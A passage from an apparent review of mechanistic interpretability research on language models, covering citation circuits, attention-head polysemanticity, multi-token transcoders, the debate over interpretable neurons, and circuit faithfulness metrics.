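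The metric leaves the late stage ambiguous. A component that raises $D$ could be making the citation more likely or making the model less likely to end the sentence, and van Dort and Heuss say they can't always tell which. They also did no path patching, so the connections between the stages are a hypothesis. L15H8 might read the mark at "Uganda" and pass it to L24H13, or the two heads might contribute independently.

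### Scaling the components

To test the map, van Dort and Heuss multiplied the outputs of important components by a constant.

| Test | Components | Factor | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missed citations in PopQA | restoring score above 0.10 | 1.2 | more than 90% recovered |
| Spurious citations in PopQA | corrupting score above 0.20 | 0.6 | 9 of 13 suppressed |
| All of PopQA | both kinds, above 0.10 | 1.1 | best balance of correct answers and appropriate citations |
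| HotpotQA, strictly correct citations | same as for all of PopQA | 1.2 | rate rose from 0.001 to 0.024 |

Recovering missed citations had almost no effect on whether the answers were right, so these components can change the decision to cite without damaging the model. But van Dort and Heuss chose them because they raise the bracket's logit relative to the full stop's, which makes a higher citation rate less surprising, and they don't report the effect of scaling a random set of the same size. The result for spurious citations, 9 out of 13 cases, has a 95% confidence interval of about 39% to 91%.

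HotpotQA is a harder test because its questions require several documents, and the strict measure counts a citation as correct only if the model cites all the required documents and no others. Over 6,808 questions, a rate of 0.001 is about 7 successes and 0.024 is about 163. With a factor of 1.3, the number of questions with both a correct answer and correct citations rose from 4 to 124. The measure misses some successes because the model sometimes wrote "from Document 1" instead of a marker.

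The components transferred to a new task without retuning, which is encouraging, but the model still failed on almost every question. One likely reason is that van Dort and Heuss chose the components for their effect on the opening bracket. Their metric doesn't cover which number the model writes after it.

### Entity matching

Van Dort and Heuss conclude that citations rely heavily on shallow heuristics, especially matching entities between the document and the question. The weakest point of this argument is the design of the distractors. Replacing "Kampala is the capital of Uganda" with, for example, "Lima is the capital of Peru" removes both the entity and the answer. When the model processes "Uganda" in the question, its attention heads may copy "Kampala" from the document to that position. The activation that van Dort and Heuss swapped could therefore contain a signal that the entity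 is repeated, the answer itself, or both.

A researcher could distinguish these possibilities by changing one thing about the document at a time while fixing the model's answer as "Kampala". The columns in the following table show whether the model would cite each document under three accounts of what it checks.

| Document | Question's entity appears | Answer's name appears | Document supports the answer |
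|---|---|---|---|
| Kampala is the capital of Uganda. | cite | cite | cite |
| Jinja is the capital of Uganda. | cite | don't cite | don't cite |
| Kampala is the home of Makerere University. | don't cite | cite | don't cite |
| Lima is the capital of Peru. | don't cite | don't cite | don't cite |

Van Dort and Heuss compared documents like the first and the last, where all three accounts agree. If the model also cited the document about Jinja, which contradicts its answer, that would be much better evidence for entity matching.

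Some behavioural evidence suggests that surface matches can redirect a citation. Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, had Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct answer questions from five passages and cite one passage after each sentence. They then took four words from an answer, added them to the end of a passage the model hadn't cited, and ran the model again. In one case, the model named Heath Ledger as the actor who played the Joker and cited an article about him. When they added four words from that answer to the plot summary of a Batman cartoon, the model cited the summary instead, although the article was still in the prompt.

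This happened for 9.1% to 14.8% of claims on three datasets based on Wikipedia, and for 2.9% on a dataset of web text. Without the added words the rate is necessarily zero, because the prompt is unchanged and the model always picks its most likely token. So adding a few words sometimes moved the citation, but usually didn't. Khan and Bhuyan also point out that the altered passage really does contain words from the claim, so a model that cites it may only be following instructions. The experiment also used a different model from van Dort and Heuss's, and tested which passage the model cites rather than whether it cites at all.

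### Citing and answering

Van Dort and Heuss also suggest that the model may decide whether to cite in a process that runs in parallel with answering. They expected a faithful citation to depend on the model's representation of the answer, but the activation at the answer token was not among the most decisive in their patching results.

This is weak evidence for separate processes. If the model writes "Kampala" in both runs, patching replaces one representation of "Kampala" with another, so the score can be low even if the citation depends on the answer. Van Dort and Heuss themselves describe a correct answer token as necessary for the citation, which is hard to reconcile with complete independence.

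Van Dort and Heuss's HotpotQA results also suggest some overlap between the citing and answering circuits. Amplifying the citation components raised the share of answers containing the right string from 0.55 to 0.64. Some of these components may help the model use the documents in general, or the model may have written longer answers, which were more likely to contain the right string by chance. Van Dort and Heuss acknowledge that they didn't map the answering circuit, so they couldn't check whether it shares components with the citing one.

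*On Mechanistic Circuits for Extractive Question-Answering* (Basu, Morariu and colleagues, 2025) maps the circuits for question answering in Vicuna-7B, Llama-3-8B and Phi-3. In one set of prompts, the document contained a false fact, such as that the Space Needle is in New York, so a model that answered "New York" must have taken this from the document. In another set, the answer in the document was replaced with something unrelated, such as a dash, so the model had to answer from memory.

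They used path patching to find the components with the largest direct effects on the output. When the model copied its answer from the document, corrupting about ten heads reduced the answer's average probability to below 5%. When the model answered from memory, they had to corrupt more than 30 heads to get a large effect, and the MLP layers were more important. The most important components for the two kinds of answer overlapped little. Removing the copying circuit also lowered accuracy on other question-answering datasets more than removing a random circuit did.

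One of the copying heads attends sharply to the answer in the document. Basu and colleagues use this head's attention to identify the sentence an answer came from. On several datasets, this was more accurate than asking the model to name its source. *Citation Failure* (2025) also produces citations from attention, using 16 selected heads in models with up to 8 billion parameters.

However, the head continued to attend to the answer's place in the document when the model answered from memory. Attention to a source therefore doesn't establish that the model used it. When Basu and colleagues increased attention to this place in the most important layers, the model answered from the document on 92% of the prompts where it had relied on memory. If the citation components read the output of a head like this one, the model could cite a document it had attended to but not used. To test this, researchers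 would need to map citing and answering in the same model. Comparing the head numbers from the two existing studies isn't enough, because Llama-3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct have different weights.

Two other studies of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct link citing to how the model processes its sources, but only by correlation. *L-CiteEval* (Tang, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) compared the number of correct citations with the number of correct passages that the model's heads attended to most while it wrote the citations. The correlation was above 0.7 on two datasets of questions that require several documents. This is some evidence that citing depends on the documents' content, although the heads could also find the right passage by matching names.

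In *FACTUM*, Dassen, Kotula and colleagues (2026) compared correct and incorrect citations at the number inside the marker. Correct ones came with larger MLP outputs and more attention to the first token of the text. A classifier using four such measures reached an AUC of 0.74, meaning it ranked a random incorrect citation as more likely to be wrong than a random correct one 74% of the time. Dassen and colleagues interpret the large MLP outputs as the model confirming the document from memory. But they measured only the length of these outputs and how closely their direction matched that of the attention output. Neither measure reveals what the MLP layers wrote, which features could help to identify.

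### A feature labelled as citation formatting

He, Shu and colleagues (2024) released *Llama Scope*, a set of 256 SAEs trained on the layers and sublayers of Llama-3.1-8B-Base, with about 32,000 or 128,000 features each. Neuronpedia labels feature 20516 in the 32,000-feature SAE for the residual stream after layer 9 as "patterns related to citations and article formatting in scholarly references".

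The label makes this feature an obvious candidate, but there are several reasons to doubt that it controls the marker:

- L15H8 and L24H13 come after layer 9. They could read the feature, but they can't have written it.
- GPT-4o-mini wrote the label automatically. The feature is active on only 0.006% of tokens, or about 190 of the 3.1 million tokens in Neuronpedia's sample.
- The tokens it most directly promotes are fragments such as "isbury" and "GuidId", with no opening bracket among them. It could still affect the bracket through later layers.
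- The instruction to cite is the same with relevant and distractor documents. A feature for citation style might be equally active in both runs, in which case it couldn't explain why the model cites in only one of them.
- The SAE learned its features from the base model, and van Dort and Heuss studied the instruction-tuned one.

The closest existing feature-level work seems to be *Toward Faithful Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025). It selects SAE features that carry information about whether a RAG answer contains a hallucination and uses them to train a small classifier. This can show which features accompany a hallucination, but it doesn't trace them to attention heads or show which ones cause the model to add a citation.

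### From feature to head to marker

The following procedure combines the methods from the earlier sections. Nobody appears to have carried it out for citations, so its outcome is unknown.

1. *Check the dictionaries.* Run the Llama Scope SAEs on the instruction-tuned model with the citation prompts. Replace the activations with their reconstructions and measure how much $D$ changes. If the preference for the bracket disappears, the behaviour depends on something in the reconstruction error, and the researcher should train new SAEs on the instruction-tuned model.
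2. *Build the prompts.* Use all four kinds of document in the table above, with many different entities. Record the logits of the bracket and the full stop separately as well as $D$, and set aside half of the questions for later tests.
3. *Look at the candidate.* Measure the activation of feature 20516 at the entity in the question and at the last token of the answer. Check whether it differs between the documents.
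4. *Look for better candidates.* Rank the features at these two positions by their estimated indirect effect on $D$, using the dictionaries for layer 9 and the later layers. Then patch the highest-ranked features exactly.
5. *Test the effect on the marker.* On the questions set aside, give the best candidate its distractor value in the relevant run, and its relevant value in the distractor run. Repeat this with random features of similar activation, and check that the answer stays the same. The researcher can also fix the feature's activation at a chosen value, a form of steering that *Steering LLMs?* (2026) uses.
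6. *Find the heads that write the feature.* Calculate how much each earlier head contributes to the feature's activation. Then corrupt the main contributors and check that the activation changes as expected.
7. *Find the heads that read the feature.* Use head loadings to see which heads carry its influence to later features, and QK attribution to see whether it affects where they attend. Then change the feature only in the query, key or value input of one head at a time.
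8. *Test the whole chain.* Corrupt a head, restore only the feature, and measure how much of the citation behaviour returns.

In step 6, the researcher can use direct feature attribution because the SAE's encoder, like a transcoder's, reads the residual stream. For feature 20516, this covers only heads in layers 0 to 9. To find out what L15H8 writes, the researcher needs a feature from a dictionary at layer 15 or later.

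Step 8 is necessary because a head can write a feature and affect the marker without the second effect depending on the first. Let $D_{\text{clean}}$ be the logit difference with the relevant document, $D_{\text{head}}$ the value after corrupting the head, and $D_{\text{head+feature}}$ the value with the head still corrupted but the feature restored to its clean activation. The share of the head's effect that the feature recovers is

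$$M = \frac{D_{\text{head+feature}} - D_{\text{head}}}{D_{\text{clean}} - D_{\text{head}}} .$$

Suppose, with invented numbers, that $D$ is 3.0 with the relevant document and −0.5 with the distractor. Corrupting L15H8 lowers $D$ to 0.9, so its corrupting score is 2.1 / 3.5 = 0.60. If restoring one feature raises $D$ to 2.4, then $M$ = 1.5 / 2.1 = 0.71. This would be good evidence that L15H8 affects the citation mainly through that feature, provided that restoring random features recovers far less. The values of $M$ for several features needn't add up to 1, because their effects can interact.

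To test a feature that L15H8 reads, the researcher reverses the order. They set the feature to its distractor value, restore L15H8's output to its clean value, and measure how much $D$ recovers. If feature 20516 matters at all, this is the version of the test that could link it to L15H8 or L24H13.

### Results that would refute the link

Each part of the claim can fail separately:

| Result | Claim it would refute |
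|---|---|
| The feature is equally active with relevant and distractor documents | it explains why the model cites only one of them |
| Changing the feature affects $D$ no more than changing random features does | it affects the marker |
| Corrupting a head leaves the feature's activation unchanged | that head writes the feature |
| Restoring the feature after corrupting the head leaves $D$ low | the head acts through the feature |
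| The feature raises the logit of "[" equally in computer code | it represents citing rather than brackets in general |

A negative result counts against the link only if the dictionary works well on these prompts. If the reconstruction error accounts for most of the effect on $D$, the model may be using a feature that the SAE failed to learn. Corrupting a single head can also understate its role if later heads compensate, so the researcher should repeat the test with the later heads held fixed.

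If a feature passes these tests, its activations on the four kinds of document would help to settle the dispute about entity matching. Suppose the model has answered "Kampala" and L15H8 acts mainly through one such feature. If the feature is active for both "Kampala is the capital of Uganda" and "Jinja is the capital of Uganda", the head would be passing on information that the document mentions Uganda, as van Dort and Heuss propose. If it is active only for the first document, the head would be passing on information about whether the document supports the answer, and their description of the mechanism as a shallow heuristic would be much harder to defend.

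## When a single head is the wrong unit

Even if L15H8 passed the tests in the citation example, "citation head" might not describe what it does on other text. Van Dort and Heuss found it with short factual questions in a single template, and very little of the text that a language model processes looks like that. The head also runs on code, recipes and dialogue. It may do something unrelated there, or its work on citations may be one case of something broader.

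In *HeadVis*, Luger, Kamath and colleagues at Anthropic (2026) built a tool for checking this. It shows the ordinary texts in which a head attends most strongly, shows which tokens the head attends from and to, and splits its attention score and output into features. They used the tool on heads in Claude 3.5 Haiku, including some that earlier studies had described on the basis of one task, and concluded that a head's behaviour on ordinary text rarely matches what a narrow task suggests.

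### Heads outside their original prompts

The label "induction head" still applied, but more loosely. Luger and colleagues scored each head by how much it attended to the token after an earlier copy of the current token. High-scoring heads in early layers mostly matched identical tokens, while those in the middle layers also matched words across languages, opposites, or the first items of two lists. One head matched rhymes. In a poem, it attended from "gleam" to the line break after "dream" because a query feature for an "ea" sound at the end of a line interacted with a key feature for a line break after an "ee" sound. It then copied the line break as a literal induction head would, so only its QK path was unusual.

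Another head has three unrelated functions. Earlier research had found that it helps the model track the width of a line of text by attending from one line break to a previous one. In ordinary text, it also connects the pieces of words that the tokenizer splits, for example by attending from "ability" to "interpret" in "interpretability". It also connects the pieces of split years, for example by attending from "776" to "1" in 1776.

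To check whether the head itself separates these jobs, Luger and colleagues took the token pairs with the largest outputs and plotted the head's queries, keys and outputs along the directions in which each varied most. The jobs formed separate clusters in all three plots. The researchers use such plots only to form hypotheses, because a direction with a lot of variation may have no effect on the attention score.

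Even a correct list of a head's jobs doesn't show exactly when the head does each one. For the years, QK attribution paired a key feature for "1" with a query feature for the three-digit ending, which suggests that the head handles every year from 1000 to 1999. But when the researchers tried different years in the same prompt, the head attended strongly only for 1000 to 1986. The attention patterns and attributions hadn't revealed this limit, and testing only a few years, such as 1776, would have missed it.

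The answer-selecting head from the multiple-choice experiments was harder to describe. None of the texts that activated it most were multiple-choice questions, and its queries, keys and outputs formed one continuous cloud. In other texts, including a sentiment classification function and a dialogue, its feature pairs had a similar form. The key feature marked some content as relevant, and the query feature was active when the model was about to produce that kind of content. The head then copied the content.

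Different features were involved each time, so these could still be many separate jobs that look alike. Luger and colleagues therefore passed the "correct answer" feature through the head's key matrix and looked for other features that the matrix maps to nearly the same direction. The closest ones marked relevant content in other contexts. These features are almost perpendicular to each other in the residual stream, so the head's weights are what group them. When they did the same for a year feature in the line-width head, the most strongly connected features were all about years.

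Their best guess is that the answer-selecting head has one broad job, of which choosing an answer is a special case. They aren't fully convinced, because they examined only a handful of texts and don't have a description of the job precise enough to test on others. A description like "attends to relevant content" is too vague because it could fit almost anything a head does.

### A head that attends to the odd one out

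In the same study, a precise description of one middle-layer head explains only part of its behaviour. The head attended mostly between places, people and teams, but the obvious relation, between players and their teams, didn't fit. It attended to the basketball player Jason Kidd from "Knicks" and not from "Nets", although he is better known for playing for the Nets. In a made-up sentence, it attended from "Madrid" to Messi, who never played for Real Madrid, rather than to Modrić, who did.

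Luger and colleagues tested the idea that the head attends to items that don't belong. They generated 185 sentences stating that five cities are in one country, when one is abroad. In 98% of them, the country token attended more to the foreign city than to any other city.

The head's weights explain this result. The researchers took the head's query for each country and its key for each city, and subtracted the average from each set. The cosine similarity between a country and its own cities averaged −0.47, so the attention score for these pairs is low. The similarity was about zero for cities in other countries. In the residual stream, before the head's matrices act, a country and its own cities have a similarity of 0.17, so the head reverses an existing relation.

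The pattern was less clear in ordinary text. Some of the head's examples had nothing to do with places, and in others it attended between places in the same region with no odd one out. In one text, it attended from "Ivory" in "Ivory Coast" to "a" in "we've had a real laugh", which makes no sense from the words alone.

In the QK attribution, the largest contribution came from an Ivory Coast feature in the query and a Zambia feature in the key. The text was about a trip to Zambia, and an earlier head had attended from "a" to the name of a Zambian charity and written Zambia features at "a". Replacing "Ivory Coast" with "Zambia" reduced the attention to "a" from 0.87 to 0.08. The median for the other 51 African countries was 0.27. This is the same preference for a mismatch, although here the country token is itself the odd one out, and it fails to match a feature rather than a visible word.

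A test on invented sentences can show that a head has a certain mechanism without showing how much of the head's behaviour that mechanism explains. Luger and colleagues think they have isolated part of what this head does with places. They also examined only one pair of tokens at a time. This method wouldn't reveal the rule if a head attends to one kind of token when it is present, and to another kind otherwise, by giving the first kind higher scores.

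### Several jobs in one head, or one job in several heads

A single head can be the wrong unit in two ways. A *polysemantic* head, like the line-width head, does several unrelated jobs. In *attention superposition*, one job is spread over several heads, so no single head's behaviour makes sense without the others. *Superposition is not “just” neuron polysemanticity* draws a similar distinction for neurons.

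A head can have several jobs without superposition because its output can point in many directions. An MLP neuron adds $a\,w$ to the residual stream, where $a$ is its activation and $w$ is a fixed vector. If the neuron has activation 3 both for a citation and for Korean text, it adds $3w$ in both cases. Later layers need information from other neurons to tell the two apart, and Luger and colleagues regard this as superposition by definition. A head's OV matrix can write in as many independent directions as its value vectors have dimensions. For example, it can write information about years along one direction and information about split words along another. A later layer that reads only the first direction gets the information about years without needing the output of other heads.

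Luger and colleagues haven't determined whether the line-width head works like this or also shares its jobs with other heads. They suggest finding weights for three separate heads that each do one of its jobs, then checking that the three outputs add up to the original head's output. The line-width head would be a good first case because its jobs are easy to tell apart.

They also suspect that some jobs are spread over several heads in a way that can't be understood one head at a time, but know of no confirmed example in a real language model. The three Name Movers in GPT-2 small don't count, because they all copy the same name and each can be described without mentioning the others. The group of heads that tracks line breaks in Haiku doesn't count either, since each head is interpretable individually, though together they perform a complex calculation. A convincing example would be a set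 of heads whose attention looks meaningless one head at a time but follows a clear rule when added together. Another would be a job done through the weak activity of many heads, each of which seems to do something else when strongly active.

### Multi-token transcoders

The strongest evidence for spread-out jobs comes from training a substitute for the attention layer. Jermyn, Lindsey and colleagues, in *Progress on Attention*, describe preliminary experiments on this at Anthropic. Their *multi-token transcoder* predicts an attention layer's output with features that each have their own mixture of the layer's heads:

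$$f_i(t) = \sum_{s \le t} \Big( \sum_h c_{i,h}\, \alpha_h(t,s) \Big)\, g_i(x_s), \qquad \hat{y}_t = \sum_i f_i(t)\, d_i .$$

An encoder computes the activation $g_i(x_s)$ of feature $i$ at each source token $s$. Learned weights $c_{i,h}$ combine the original heads' attention patterns $\alpha_h$ into one pattern for the feature, and this pattern moves the activation to token $t$. The feature then writes along its direction $d_i$.

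Suppose a feature has activation 4 at "Smith". It uses head A with weight 0.8 and head B with weight 0.4, and these heads put 0.5 and 0.25 of their attention on "Smith". The combined attention is 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.25 = 0.5, so the feature arrives with activation 2. The weights $c_{i,h}$ are the same for every text, whereas a head loading is calculated for one edge in one text.

Jermyn and colleagues trained multi-token transcoders with 100,000 features on an 18-layer model and found many features with clear attention patterns. One attended to surprising items, such as the occasional 2 in a list of 1s. When they restricted each feature to a single head, the transcoders usually needed two to four times as many active features to reach the same accuracy, and more of the features attended between apparently unrelated tokens.

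They took this as moderate evidence for attention superposition, and it suggests that heads are inconvenient units for a sparse description. But it isn't the example Luger and colleagues are looking for, because a feature might also need several heads when each does a similar job we can understand and their outputs add up. To confirm that one job is spread across several heads, someone would have to take one such feature and show that its heads can't be understood separately.

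A single job may also be spread across heads in several layers. Jermyn and colleagues trained SAEs on the heads' value vectors in layers 4 and 10 of the same model. One SAE for both layers needed about half as many active features as two separate SAEs with the same combined error. An analyst who studies one layer at a time may therefore count a single feature twice.

An important limitation of multi-token transcoders is that they take the attention patterns from the original model, so they can't explain them. They also accumulate errors from layer to layer.

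### Why rank-one outputs split some behaviours

Each feature in a multi-token transcoder writes along a single direction $d_i$, so its OV matrix has rank one. This works for a rule such as "promote 'then' if 'If' came earlier", where the head always writes the same output, but not for a copying head, which has to write "1998" in one text and "board" in another. The transcoder has to learn a separate feature for each copied token, although all these features follow the same rule about where to attend.

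Jermyn and colleagues found groups of induction features that had almost identical mixtures of heads and differed only in what they moved. It is unclear how to merge these features into single copying units, because nothing clearly marks where one unit should end and the next begin. When the researchers clustered the features by their mixtures of heads, the cluster sizes varied smoothly over a wide range, without a clear gap between narrow rules and broad copying.

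*Low-rank sparse attention* has the same limitation on the output side. It replaces the original heads with a larger set of sparse units and learns new QK matrices, each shared by a group of units. It doesn't reuse the original attention patterns, so it can in principle separate two jobs that one head performs. However, its new patterns might not be the ones that the model computes. Its QK matrices are also about as hard to interpret as those of ordinary heads, and *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition* found that making them smaller reduced accuracy.

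An earlier idea at Anthropic avoids the rank-one restriction. Jermyn and colleagues trained a wide *attention replacement layer*, with many more heads than the original, to produce the same output. Instead of fixing the rank of each head, they tried penalising complexity with

$$\sum_{\text{heads}} \big( \lVert W_{QK} \rVert_{*}\, \lVert W_{OV} \rVert_{*} \big)^{\beta}, \qquad \tfrac12 < \beta < 1 ,$$

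where $\lVert W \rVert_{*}$ is the sum of a matrix's singular values. A small calculation shows how the penalty separates unrelated jobs but keeps a copying rule together. Let all non-zero singular values be 1 and $\beta$ = 0.75. Two unrelated rules of rank one cost 1 + 1 = 2 in separate heads and $(2 \times 2)^{0.75}$ = 2.8 in a shared head, so training should separate them. A copying rule with a QK matrix and an OV matrix of rank four costs $(4 \times 4)^{0.75}$ = 8 in one head. Splitting its output over four heads that share the same attention rule costs $4 \times (4 \times 1)^{0.75}$ = 11.3.

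The researchers found some heads for specific rules and some that seemed to do induction, but the results were messy. They blame problems with training and think the approach could probably still work.

| Replacement unit | Where its attention comes from | What it can write | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention-output SAE feature | the original heads, in proportions that vary with the text | one direction | doesn't explain attention |
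| Multi-token transcoder feature | a fixed mixture of the original heads | one direction | doesn't explain attention |
| Low-rank sparse attention unit | a new QK matrix shared with other units | one direction | its attention may differ from the model's |
| Head in an attention replacement layer | its own new QK matrix | several directions, if the penalty allows | hard to train |

The QK path may also need units of higher rank. Jermyn and colleagues tried to reconstruct attention patterns from pairs of query and key features, with each query feature interacting with only one key feature. They couldn't match the patterns accurately with a small number of active pairs. Whatever the total number of features, roughly a thousand induction features accounted for nearly all of the reconstruction, including some specific ones such as a feature for induction on surnames. The researchers suspect that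 rank-one pairs can't describe attention adequately, and moved on to units with more dimensions.

Luger and colleagues think most attention units might have a rank of two to six, a range in which researchers have interpreted features before. Some might have nearly the full rank of a head. Such a unit would be hard to describe even if it had only one function, and the answer-selecting head could be an example.

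### Models with sparse attention or weights

Another way to get better units is to change the model. Researchers can train it further with a penalty on attention. In *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training*, a version of GPT-2 made sparse this way needed far fewer heads to account for the same share of an attribution graph. A more drastic option is to keep most weights at zero during training, so that each unit has few enough connections for a researcher to follow them all.

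When a model is itself trained to be sparse, the units of explanation are part of the model, so there is no reconstruction error to explain. But the explanation applies only to the sparse model. A circuit found in a sparse version of GPT-2 is at best a hypothesis about why ordinary GPT-2 made a prediction, because the extra training may have moved the computation to different heads. A model trained to be sparse from the start has no original to match, but it doesn't help explain a model that already exists.

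Sparsity also doesn't guarantee that each unit has only one function. A model that uses fewer heads for each behaviour could still use the same head for several behaviours, as Haiku does with its line-width head. Bricken and colleagues found a similar problem with neurons, which were still hard to interpret even when the model could use only one at a time.

### Do MLP layers need learned features?

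All of these methods are based on the assumption that a model's own parts are poor units of explanation. In October 2026, Nick Cammarata, a researcher at Goodfire, argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that this assumption is mostly wrong for MLP neurons. He had co-written *Zoom In*, which made a neuron that responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars a standard example of polysemanticity. He now thinks the neuron detects a V shape that they share.

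He also rejects the best-known evidence for superposition in the same image classifier, a circuit in which a car feature appears to spread into unrelated dog neurons. He points out that no later neuron uses the combination, so the network isn't storing the car there. In his account, most neurons that seem to mix concepts started with one concept and expanded to related ones during training, a process he calls *recursive generalization*. For example, a neuron that detected the letters "iy" came to detect "diy" and then "do it yourself". When he retrained the classifier with later improvements in architecture, at the same size and on the same data, he found 99% to 100% of the neurons in its last layer easy to interpret, compared with almost none before.

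For language models, Cammarata relies on a preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B, which counted the positive and negative sides of each neuron separately. It estimated that about 90% of these sides have one main job, 7% have two related jobs, and 2% to 4% remain unexplained. He warns that the figures depend on how many weak activations are included and on what counts as one thing.

The audit is too informal to settle the matter, but his colleagues followed it with more direct tests. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its MLP blocks for each token. Removing the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations in these blocks raised the prediction loss by only 2.9%. The few strong activations therefore account for most of what the blocks contribute to prediction, and they are also the easiest to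 describe.

Tigges and colleagues then had AI agents write a description of each neuron they tested. A second language model used the description to tell passages that activate the neuron from random text, with 95% accuracy. This figure alone is weak evidence, because random text is an easy comparison. In a harder test, simulating the neuron's strong activations from the description undid 73% of the damage that a simulation could at most have undone after the neuron was switched off. The agents also wrote texts that activated neurons more strongly than anything in a sample of 10 billion tokens. That is better evidence than a label like "V shape" that someone thought of after seeing the examples.

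Tigges and colleagues group a neuron's activations by the circuits they take part in as well as by the texts that cause them. They found that most neurons had a single group or one dominant group, but they acknowledge that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic.

*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) looks at what neurons write. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct contributes to "John" both when the prompt is about the password cracker John the Ripper and when it is about the author of the fourth Gospel. Later layers can use this output without working out which case applies, so the neuron doesn't need the help from other neurons that Luger and colleagues describe. Shone and Dunlap found that neurons wrote two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. Facts usually depended on many neurons, but those neurons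 generally represented concepts related to the fact.

Hanna, Liu and Variengien had already explained the greater-than behaviour with MLP neurons, and Arora and colleagues had reproduced subject-verb agreement with a circuit of about 200 neurons. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) found that neurons were usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples at detecting harmful text, but steered models about as well as trained methods.

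### Objections to the case for neurons

Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, called Cammarata's essay interesting but "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability", according to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher*. He thinks its definition of a single-meaning neuron is too loose, and several of its examples still look polysemantic to him.

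How a job is defined matters because a broad enough description can cover almost any set of texts. *NeuronScope* (2026), by contrast, has language models break a neuron's activations into small conditions, then cluster them. It can divide a single neuron into one cluster for causes and another for the use of prepositions, though someone else might call these two related uses of one neuron. The count of jobs depends on the definition, so it can't settle the dispute, but testing whether a description predicts new activations can at least show whether it is useful.

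The choice of measure also makes some comparisons misleading. Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* reports that Cammarata now finds one main meaning in about 70% of 500 randomly chosen neurons in GPT-2 XL, while his 2023 project could interpret 1.7%. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes about AI, points out in *I Can See Everything* (2026) that 1.7% and the 90% claimed for newer models aren't directly comparable. The newer figures come from better tools, but they also measure something different.

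Nanda's other objection, also in Hindustan Times, would apply even if every label were right. A researcher may understand part of what a neuron does without being able to guarantee that nothing is missing. A neuron for pointed objects might contribute to something harmful only in combination with a neuron for socks. Other critics question how far the findings extend. *Media Monitor* (2026), summarising an article in MIT Technology Review, reports that Chris Potts of Stanford University considers the essay little more than a hunch. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimates that researchers understand less than 0.01% of the inner workings of the best models.

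The later experiments address part of this criticism by testing descriptions on new text and measuring what happens when neurons are switched off. They don't address the objection about combinations, which also applies to features from a sparse dictionary. Most of them come from Goodfire, the company that made the original claim, although Shone and Dunlap's results are broadly consistent with Goodfire's.

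Readable neurons would only partly help explain attention heads. They could replace MLP features at both ends of a connection, and researchers could calculate each head's contribution much as they do for transcoder features. In many recent models, however, each neuron multiplies two weighted sums of its inputs, so the contributions no longer simply add up. Even where they do, the calculation assigns the connection to a whole head, so it can't show whether a head like the line-width head has one function or three. QK attribution would also still have to account for information that other heads wrote to the residual stream.

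## Testing whether the map is right

A circuit, whether its parts are heads, features or neurons, is a claim about how a model works, and it can be wrong in four ways. The parts may not be enough to produce the output. A transcoder or other substitute may produce the right output by a different route from the model's. The labels may misdescribe the features. The explanation may fit the prompts a researcher studied but not others. Each possibility needs its own test. For example, the local replacement model behind an attribution graph would reproduce the output exactly even if every label were wrong, so matching the output doesn't test the labels.

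### Does the circuit reproduce the output?

Wang and colleagues' IOI circuit kept 87% of the logit difference when they disabled the rest of GPT-2 small. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) repeated the test with small changes in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* and got very different scores, some above 100% or below zero. A score above 100% means the circuit alone gives the right name a larger logit lead over the wrong name than the full model does, and a score below zero means it gives the wrong name the higher logit.

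| Change to the test | Effect on the IOI circuit's score |
|---|---|
| Disable single connections instead of whole heads | higher |
| Insert values from one corrupted prompt instead of averages over many | lower |
| Ignore which token positions belong to the circuit | lower |
| Compute the averages from more sentences | higher |
| Calculate a percentage for each prompt before averaging | higher |

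Wang and colleagues described their circuit as a set of connections at particular token positions, but tested it by disabling whole heads. Miller and colleagues disabled connections instead, which fits that description better, and got a median score well over 100%.

The last row of the table shows how an average can hide errors. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the full model's logit difference is 4 on one prompt and 1 on another, and the circuit alone gives 3 and 2. Both average 2.5, so the circuit scores 100% even though it doesn't match the model on either prompt. If we calculate a score for each prompt first, we get 75% and 200%, which average 137.5%. Miller and colleagues found this kind of spread in the IOI circuit, with a few prompts scoring tens of thousands of percent. They concluded that the circuit is faithful on average but not for many individual prompts.

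Some of these choices have no right answer. Miller and colleagues showed this with a tiny transformer compiled from a program rather than trained, so its algorithm is known. One of its connections carries only token positions. Replacing the connection's values with zeros destroys this information, but replacing them with values from another input changes nothing because the positions are the same, so the connection belongs to the circuit only under the first method. Three automatic search methods had seemed to miss parts of this model's true circuit, but they recovered it perfectly once Miller and colleagues defined the true circuit using the same kind of replacement as the searches.

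The same question arises for the IOI circuit. Replacing activations with zeros also removes the signal that a name should come next, so a faithful circuit has to include the mechanism that produces this signal. Replacing them with averages over similar sentences leaves the signal in place. Readers therefore can't interpret a faithfulness score without knowing how it was measured, and can't directly compare the IOI circuit's 87% with the 0.21 of the hand-labelled agreement circuits.

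A lenient test can also make a circuit look better than it is. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) notes that most studies keep all outgoing connections of the selected components, even if the search selected only some of them, so the circuit can use connections that the search left out. The paper also warns against judging a circuit by how many components it shares with a known one, because moderate overlap doesn't predict faithfulness.

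A circuit can be sufficient to produce an output even when other parts of the model also contribute to it. *Sparse Transformer* (2026) searched for small circuits of neurons behind 16 predictions in simple stories. A median of 12 neurons was enough to reach 95% of the full model's performance. Removing 20-neuron circuits typically cut the probability of the predicted word to about 12% of its original value, while removing 11 random neurons had almost no effect. But for some prompts, much of the probability remained after the circuit was removed, so other neurons must support the same word.

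### Statistical tests of published circuits

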